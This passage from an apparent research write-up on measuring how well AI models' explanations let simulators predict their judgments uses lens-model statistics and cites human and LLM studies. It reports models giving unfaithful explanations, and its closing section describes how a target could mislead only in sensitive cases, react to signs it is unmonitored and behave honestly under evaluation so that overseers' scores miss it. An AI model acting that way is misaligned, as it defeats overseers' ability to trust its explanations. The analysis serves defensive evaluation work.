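That percentage depends on who wrote the substitute and on replacing one explanation with the other instead of showing both. Suppose the simulator reads both and reaches an achievement of 0.800. The target's explanation then adds 0.112 to the achievement with the substitute alone, while the substitute adds 0.021 to the achievement with the target's explanation alone. Most of what the substitute conveys is also in the target's explanation, and any way of dividing credit for that shared part between the two is a convention.

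### Splitting the gain by what changed in the simulator

The lens model equation gives a different split of the same 0.215. The simulator's achievement can rise because its weights match the target's better (G), because the cues predict its answers better (R_S), or because the residual term grows. Using the averages of the values before and after the explanation, the three parts are:

matching = (change in G) × R_T × (average R_S) = 0.293 × 0.860 × 0.800 = 0.202

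consistency = (change in R_S) × R_T × (average G) = 0.025 × 0.860 × 0.841 = 0.018

residual = 0.089 − 0.094 = −0.005

Almost all of the gain comes from better matching. If most of it had come from consistency, the explanation would have made the simulator steadier without teaching it much about the target's priorities.

Again, the split isn't unique. G × R_S is like the area of a rectangle. When both sides grow, the new area includes a small corner that exists only because both grew. Here the corner contributes 0.006, and using averages gives half of it to each side. Giving it all to matching would make the shares 0.205 for matching and 0.015 for consistency, and giving it all to consistency would make them 0.199 and 0.021. How to assign the change in the residual term is also debatable. The term shrinks although C stays at 0.30, because a simulator that follows the cues more closely has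 a smaller remainder. Subtracting that loss from consistency's share would reduce it from 0.018 to 0.013. These choices matter little here, but the corner is large when an explanation changes both G and R_S a lot.

The split by author answers who could have written a useful explanation, and the split by component answers what the explanation did to the simulator. Neither can replace the other, but the evaluator can combine them by applying the component formulas to each step:

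| | Supplied by the substitute | Added by the target's explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.201 |
| Consistency | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Residual | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Total | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.215 |

The totals for matching and consistency differ by 0.001 from the earlier figures because the averages are now taken over two steps instead of one.

The evaluator can also split the gain by cue, using the products of the two models' weights. With the target's explanation, blood pressure's contribution rises from 0.24 to 0.56, cholesterol's falls from 0.21 to 0.12, and age's falls from 0.02 to 0.01. A cue's contribution can fall even as its weight moves closer to the target's, as happens with cholesterol. If the explanation had only lowered the cholesterol weight from 0.7 to 0.4, cholesterol would have contributed less, but G would have risen from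 0.694 to 0.820. The contributions therefore show which cues the agreement comes from, but the evaluator needs G to tell whether the weights became more like the target's. When cues are correlated, they share some of the credit, so their contributions also depend on how the evaluator chooses to divide it.

### People who learn to predict each other

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem in experiments on interpersonal learning, in which one person learns to predict another's judgments. Hammond, Wilkins and Todd introduced these experiments in 1966. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe this work as covering how people learn both from and about one another.

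The same distinction applies to a simulator, and the evaluator can draw it for each cue by fitting the same regression to the simulator's own answers, collected with and without the explanation. If the explanation changes a cue's weight in both the simulator's own answers and its predictions, this suggests that the simulator learned from the target, whereas a change only in its predictions suggests that it learned about the target.

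In related experiments on disagreement, the researchers trained two people to rely on different cues and then gave them new cases to judge. Each person made a judgment and told the other. The two then had to agree on a joint answer, and afterward each privately reconsidered.

In 1976, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed this research and reported that pairs often kept disagreeing after their weights had become similar. People gave up their old weights faster than they learned to apply new ones, so the G between the two people rose while their consistency fell. An explanation could do the same to a simulator. In the running example, suppose G rises to 0.987 but R_S drops from 0.787 to 0.553. The part of achievement that comes from the cues is then 0.470, the same as before the explanation. The simulator's weights now nearly match the target's, but a tester who looked only at achievement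 would probably conclude that the explanation had taught it nothing.

Dhir and Markman came closer to testing an explanation in 1984, when they gave husbands and wives feedback on how their spouses saw a judgment task, then measured how well each could predict the other's policy. The feedback affected husbands and wives differently. Explanations likewise help some simulators more than others, so the evaluator should report changes in weights separately for each simulator.

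### Which kind of feedback changes people's weights

Research on feedback gives some idea of what an explanation should contain. In 1965, Todd and Hammond had people make eight blocks of 25 judgments. After each block, some participants learned how accurate they had been, how they had used each cue and how well each cue really predicted the outcome. They judged more accurately than participants who learned only the correct answers. But they received all three kinds of information together, so the experiment couldn't show which kind helped.

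Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested the kinds of feedback separately and in combination. In their study, 133 students predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win, then tried again a week later. For the second attempt, some learned how the cues related to the teams' wins, some learned how they themselves had used the cues, some got both, and some also learned how well the two matched. A control group got no feedback. Students who learned how the cues related to wins did better than the control group. Learning about their own use of the cues didn't help, either alone or when added to the information about wins. Students rated all the kinds of feedback about equally understandable and helpful, so their ratings would not have identified the useful one.

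This fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that information about the task works best. Across 163 sets of learning trials, the product of G and R_S rose by 0.35 on average with such information and by 0.28 with no feedback. These averages aren't directly comparable because the groups began at different levels, but the advantage remained in regressions that controlled for starting level and task features. The regressions didn't show the same reliable advantage for achievement itself.

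For a simulator, a statement like "I treat blood pressure as decisive and cholesterol as secondary" would be task information. Telling the simulator that it relies too much on cholesterol would instead give it information about its own judgments, which might help little, by analogy with the students.

How much a judge can gain from an explanation depends on what the judge already believes. Adelman (1981) found that feedback of the kind Todd and Hammond used was better than correct answers alone when the subject matter didn't suggest to people how the cues worked. Heart disease does suggest this to a simulator, since any language model has been trained on text saying that high blood pressure is a bad sign. If the target follows the textbook, explaining it may therefore change the weights very little. The same explanation might change them a lot if the cues had meaningless names.

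Karelaia and Hogarth's data also suggest that a target's cue weights are easier to match when they are equal. The average G was 0.91 when all the cues deserved equal weight and 0.80 when each cue outweighed all the smaller ones combined. The target in the running example is of the second type (0.8 is more than 0.3 + 0.1, and 0.3 is more than 0.1). If simulators also start from roughly equal weights, explanations can add the most when the target relies mainly on one cue.

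### Telling language models a court's weights

In their study of the European Court of Human Rights, Weller and Barkett also measured how guidance changed language models' cue weights. The ten models first decided the 1,000 cases unaided, then decided them again with a description of how the court had weighted each cue in the past. The description was based on a regression on the court's decisions and listed each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator.

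The guidance moved the weights of eight of the ten models towards the court's, but only three of the shifts were statistically significant. The table shows those three models and the two for which Weller and Barkett report that the guidance had little room to help. The last column divides each change in similarity by the difference between the starting similarity and the maximum of 1.

| Model | Similarity before | Change | Similarity after | Share of gap closed |
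|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | +0.906 | 0.695 | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | +0.682 | 0.625 | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.592 | +0.176 | 0.768 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | +0.045 | 0.889 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | +0.045 | 0.869 | 26% |

GPT-5.4-nano initially weighted the cues somewhat against the court's pattern, and the guidance reversed this. GPT-5.4-mini barely changed because it already weighted the cues much as the court did. But a lack of room to improve can't explain every small effect. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 started at 0.083 and 0.062, with almost as much room to improve as Claude Haiku, and neither improved significantly.

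Weller and Barkett also tried telling each model how its weights differed from the court's and asking it to correct them. This helped Claude Haiku even more (+0.755) but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.842 to about 0.50, apparently by disrupting weights that were already good. As with people, plain information about the task was the safer kind of feedback.

The experiment has no condition equivalent to the substitute. GPT-5.4-nano may have improved because it was given the court's particular weights, or it might have improved just as much with any competent lawyer's list of what makes a trial unfair. A third condition, with weights taken from another court or from a model's general knowledge of the law, would have shown which was true.

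### Guidance that models followed only in part

The same guidance had much less effect when five of the models judged loan applications. All five moved towards the bank's past policy, but by only 0.007 to 0.240. None ended with a similarity above 0.21, and accuracy stayed close to chance.

The weights on individual cues show more than the overall similarity does. Weller and Barkett calculated each cue's share of each model's total weight. With guidance, the average share rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for checking account status, from 0.06 to 0.18 for loan length, and from 0.08 to 0.16 for loan size, which brought the models closer to the bank. But the models moved away from the bank on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the bank had weighted at 0.13. GPT-5.4-mini went from 0.12 to 0.02 and Claude Haiku from 0.15 to 0.03, and no model's weight rose. The average weight on sex and marital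 status stayed at about half of the bank's 0.16.

These figures measure the size of each weight but not its direction. A model could rely on the checking account as heavily as the bank did and still treat a good sign as a bad one, which may partly explain why the overall similarity stayed so low.

Weller and Barkett offer several explanations for the weak response. The models may have refused to copy a discriminatory policy, they may be unable to adopt any arbitrary policy, or they may be bad at judging credit. The models did follow some of the other guidance, which favours refusal as the explanation for the protected characteristics. But refusal can't explain why the models remained near chance even though they were free to use every other cue.

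When the models were asked to correct themselves, Grok overcorrected. Told that it approved fewer applicants than the bank's 70%, it went from approving 37.5% to approving 99.5%. Weights fitted to answers that hardly vary mean very little, so Weller and Barkett left that result out of the comparison. An evaluator who runs the three fits should check for the same problem before interpreting a change in weights.

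The most important difference for a simulation test is that these models were making their own decisions rather than predicting the bank's. A model that won't count an applicant's nationality against her might still correctly predict that the bank would. Asking for predictions would show whether the model had learned the bank's policy but declined to follow it, or had never learned it.

The targets were also institutions, whose decisions came from many people over many years. A single language model may follow a more regular policy, which would make it easier to describe and learn. The guidance came from a regression on the institution's actual decisions, so it was about as accurate as a list of weights could be. A target's explanation of itself may be less accurate. When Weller and Barkett examined models' self-reported importance labels for each cue, Claude Haiku labelled foreign-worker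 status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although its fitted weight on that cue was small. A simulator that relied on those labels would have moved its weights in the wrong direction.

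## Locating where information is lost between target, explanation and simulator

An explanation can be wrong before any simulator reads it, as when Claude Haiku labelled foreign-worker status as highly important but gave it little weight. A simulator can also make poor use of an accurate explanation. The gain may be low in both cases, so the evaluator needs three sets of weights to tell them apart. The regression on the target's answers gives the weights the target used, and the regression on the simulator's predictions gives the weights the simulator adopted after reading the explanations. The third set is the stated weights, which are how much each cue mattered according to the explanation.

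### Turning an explanation into weights

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the stated influence of concepts on a target's answers with their measured influence. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The target answers each version several times. A concept's measured effect is the average shift in the target's answers, calculated as a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The second model also judges whether each of the target's explanations implies that the concept influenced the answer. The share of explanations that do is the concept's stated effect. The faithfulness score is the correlation between stated and measured effects.

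In one example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Regression weights also have a direction and a size, so the coding has to record both. One way to do it is this:

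1. Choose a coder that is neither the target nor the simulator. Give it the cue list from the regressions but not the fitted weights.
2. For each explanation, have the coder mark which cues the target presents as reasons for its answer. A cue that the target merely describes, or dismisses as irrelevant, scores zero.
3. Have the coder grade each reason from 1 (minor) to 3 (decisive) and note its direction. "His normal blood pressure argues against disease" implies that high blood pressure argues for it.
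4. Average the signed grades for each cue over all the explanations, then divide by the sum of their absolute values to get shares. Convert the used and adopted weights to shares in the same way.
5. Have a second coder repeat a sample, to see how far the results depend on the coder.

In the running example, the target's weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 become shares of 67% for blood pressure, 25% for cholesterol and 8% for age.

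A single explanation is a poor guide to these shares, because a cue's contribution to one answer is its weight multiplied by its value. If a patient's blood pressure is average, the target has no reason to mention it, even if it weights blood pressure heavily. The evaluator therefore needs explanations for many patients. The grades are also crude, so it is worth asking the target directly for a number for each cue and checking whether the two methods agree.

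### Four failures and how to tell them apart

The table shows a successful explanation and four kinds of failure. The target's weights for blood pressure, cholesterol and age are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 throughout, and the simulator's weights are listed in the same order.

| Outcome | Do stated weights match used weights? | Simulator's weights before → after | G before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
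| Success | Yes | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 → 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.69 → 0.99 | Large |
| Redundant | Yes | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 → no change | 0.99 → 0.99 | None, from a high baseline |
| Inaccurate | No, cholesterol comes first | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 → 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.99 → 0.69 | Negative |
| Ignored | Yes | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 → no change | 0.69 → 0.69 | None, from a low baseline |
| Misread | Yes | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 → 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.69 → 0.67 | Slightly negative |

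The misreading could happen if the target wrote that blood pressure was the deciding factor despite the patient's age, and the simulator inferred that age was important.

The diagnosis requires the weights stated in the explanation. Suppose an inaccurate explanation ranks cholesterol first, and the simulator already did the same. The simulator's weights don't change and the gain is zero, just as when a simulator fails to use an accurate explanation. A tester who hadn't coded the explanation might blame the simulator for the target's mistake.

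A positive gain doesn't prove that the explanation is accurate either. G would also rise if the explanation falsely described the target as weighting all three cues equally and the simulator relied on that description.

The evaluator can measure how far the simulator moved towards the stated weights with a least-squares slope:

uptake = Σ(a − b)(s − b) / Σ(s − b)²

where b is a cue's share in the simulator's weights before it reads the explanation, a is the share afterwards, s is the stated share, and the sums run over the cues. Uptake is 1 if the simulator adopts the stated weights completely and 0 if it doesn't move towards them at all. It is 0.79 for the successful explanation and 0.21 for the misread one. A low uptake could also mean that the simulator hardly moved, so the evaluator should check how much of the movement was in the right direction. Measured by squared distance, over 99%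 of the movement was towards the stated weights in the successful case, and only 11% in the misread case. If the simulator's original weights already match the stated ones, the denominator is close to zero and uptake means nothing. With an accurate explanation, that is the redundant case.

An overseer should respond differently to each failure. A redundant explanation is no reason to distrust the target, and a simulator with different prior beliefs might still need it. If the explanation is inaccurate, the overseer should predict from the target's fitted weights rather than rely on the target's account of itself on that topic. If the simulator ignored an accurate explanation, the overseer should change the simulator or its instructions. If the simulator misread an accurate explanation, a plain list of cues and weights might work better than prose. Real explanations will often mix these failures,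 for example right about blood pressure but wrong about age, so the comparison should also cover each cue separately.

### How accurately models state their weights

The loss between the weights a model uses and the weights it states is easiest to measure when the experimenter has chosen the weights it uses. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had random weights between −100 and +100 on five attributes. The models saw 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights. They learned the preferences well, and regressions on their new choices gave weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

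The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the models' reports correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the used weights. A simulator that adopted the reported weights exactly would have a G of only about 0.5 if the attributes were uncorrelated. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because an estimate based on 50 choices per agent contains noise, which lowers the correlation.

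Training can reduce this loss of information. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the agents, their reports for the other half correlated with the weights they used at 0.74 and 0.75. Training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these are 2024 models, and the task gave them no incentive to hide their preferences.

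*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used an easier test, asking models only which attribute mattered most. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices and used it to calculate which attribute contributed most to each new decision. The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the calculated one in only 61.0% of cases.

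That 61% is less impressive than it looks, because often only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option. If the researchers drew the ratings evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the regression roughly half the time.

Many of the mismatches involved near-ties. Freedman and Toni found 42% disagreement in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Comparing full sets of weights would treat near-ties more fairly than comparing only the top attribute.

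Further experiments suggest that when the regression and the model disagreed about which attribute mattered, the regression was more often right. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute the regression had identified changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The models' answers were still informative, since the named attribute often did matter, and the models almost never named an irrelevant one, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label.

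### What people know about their own weights

Judgment researchers have compared people's stated and fitted weights for decades. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early regression studies in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. Brehmer and Brehmer (1988) listed the field's general conclusions, including that judges rely on few cues and have little insight into their own policies. People tend to overrate their minor cues and underrate the few they mostly rely on.

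An AI explanation that lists several factors as if they were equally important has the same flaw, but it can still be useful. Suppose the target's stated shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, but the shares it actually used are 67%, 25% and 8%. A simulator that adopted the stated shares would have a G of 0.89, well above the unaided simulator's 0.69, because the stated shares rank the cues in the right order.

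The poor record may partly reflect how researchers asked. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had people look for their own policy among other people's, and found more insight than earlier studies had suggested. People may recognise weights they can't put into words. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test with 32 British family doctors, who tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had derived statistically. An evaluator could test a target in the same way, by showing it several sets of weights and asking which is its own.

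The regression can also be at fault. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions, one inferred statistically from the judgments and one drawn from the judge's description, so a mismatch could come from an error in either. Phelps and Shanteau (1978) found that judges seemed to use at most three cues when the cues were naturally correlated, but the same judges used between nine and eleven when the cues were uncorrelated. Anyone who had compared the first result with the judges' own accounts might have wrongly concluded that they were inventing reasons. With a language model, the evaluator can avoid much of this problem by using uncorrelated cues and collecting thousands of answers.

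### When explanations change predictions without improving them

An explanation also has to help whoever reads it. In an early large test, *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills, Su and colleagues had a language model predict how other models would answer questions about safety-relevant situations, using explanations from several methods. Averaged over all topics, no method led to better predictions than having no explanation.

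*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar result with newer tools and examines why it occurs. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether edits to a prompt would change odd behaviour by Gemma 3 27B. It did this both from the transcript alone and with up to five queries to one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features.

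None of the tools helped. Opus had an 81.4% chance of ranking a randomly chosen edit that mattered above one that didn't when it had the transcript alone, and between 80.8% and 81.2% with the tools. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79.3% to 65.4% when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus's yes/no predictions, mostly towards predicting that the edit would make no difference. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a test where the target usually keeps its answer, the same shift might have looked like a gain.

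The same tool can help in some cases and mislead in others. In one case where it helped, a user shared decompiled code, and Gemma wrongly described part of it as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus first attributed the mistake to the surrounding decompiler output, based on the transcript. The tool's descriptions did not mention decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association, and Opus changed its prediction to the correct one.

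In another case, a user asked about Twitch streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Opus had reached the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

The tool's outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever how they were related, which would have been the most useful information. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found only three (0.6%) for which the descriptions Opus selected included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these edits and 30% of those that had no effect. But the clues were largely redundant, since adding them to the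 prediction from the transcript improved its ranking score by only 0.001, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

When a simulator leaves its weights unchanged, the evaluator can ask it in a separate conversation which cue the explanation presents as most important. A wrong answer points to misreading, while a right answer suggests the simulator understood the explanation but didn't apply it. *What Counts as Evidence?* shows how large the gap between understanding information and applying it can be. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol could both tell almost perfectly which of two conflicting sources had the better record. But when the researchers swapped the sources' records, GPT-6 Sol's choice followed the more reliable source every time, while Qwen's choices didn't change at all.

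Better instructions can sometimes close the gap. The researchers gave two other Qwen models with 27 billion parameters an organised record of the evidence. Adding an explicit principle for weighing that evidence increased the effect of the sources' reliability on the models' choices by 39 and 47 percentage points. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable response. If a simulator seems unaffected by explanations, an evaluator could try telling it how to apply the stated weights before concluding that the explanations are useless.

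### Explanations that mislead every simulator

An average gain can also hide explanations that do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five simulators to the wrong prediction. Among the ten models with reported rates, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B.

In one of their examples, a car dilemma, GPT-5.2 had the car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it had the car swerve and kill the men. Under the stated principle, the car would continue straight ahead both times, so a simulator that read the explanation correctly would get the second case wrong. In the table's terms, this explanation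 was inaccurate, not misread. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

Their definition doesn't require any simulator to have been right without the explanation, so the rates may include cases that all five would have got wrong anyway. Some cases may also reflect a target that answers inconsistently. Even so, the rates suggest that looking for disagreement between simulators could miss many bad explanations. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the simulators were wrong about 18% of the time on average, and all five were wrong in 7.7% of cases, so unanimous mistakes made up roughly 43% of wrong predictions.

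Mayne and colleagues also looked for features that explanations were especially misleading about. They divided the rate of highly misleading explanations when a feature changed by the rate when that feature stayed the same. In the breast cancer cases, the ratio was 1.83 for radiation therapy but close to 1 for the tumour's degree of malignancy, which influenced the models' answers most. For income predictions, explanations were more misleading about education and occupation than about sex, race or age. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had trouble putting their reasoning into words and were not mainly hiding social bias. The nursing example suggests that this may depend on the task.

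On the car dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made predictions worse even on average, giving a negative NSG. Gemma 3 12B had one of the better overall NSGs, but on these dilemmas even the upper end of its 95% interval was −17.4%. An overseer who knew only the overall figure might have trusted its explanations here, even though they made predictions worse.

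### A target with a reason to mislead

The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. A target with such a reason could give honest explanations in almost every case and mislead only where it had something to gain.

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts 72% of 1,000 test cases without explanations, and honest explanations would raise this to 82%, for an NSG of 36%. If the target misleads the simulator into getting 20 sensitive cases wrong, accuracy is still 80.4%. NSG is 30%, which is higher than that of several models Mayne and colleagues tested, so the score would not alert an overseer.

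Average weights are no better at revealing such a target. Suppose it reacts to a cue present in only 2% of cases, such as a sign that nobody is monitoring it. Even if the cue shifts its answer by one standard deviation each time, the standardised weight is only 0.14. If the cues are uncorrelated, a simulator that missed this cue but matched all the others perfectly would still have a G of about 0.99 with the target in the running example. If the cue never appears in the test, or the evaluator leaves it off the list, comparing used and stated weights won't show that anything is missing.

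An overseer who suspects a particular motive should therefore test the relevant cases separately, by building several hundred that change only the suspected cue and reporting the rate of misleading explanations for that group alone. If none of 300 independently drawn cases produces a misleading explanation, the true rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But this estimate holds only if the target behaves in the test as it does in use. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had detected they were being evaluated, and a target with a reason to mislead would also have a reason to be honest during a test.
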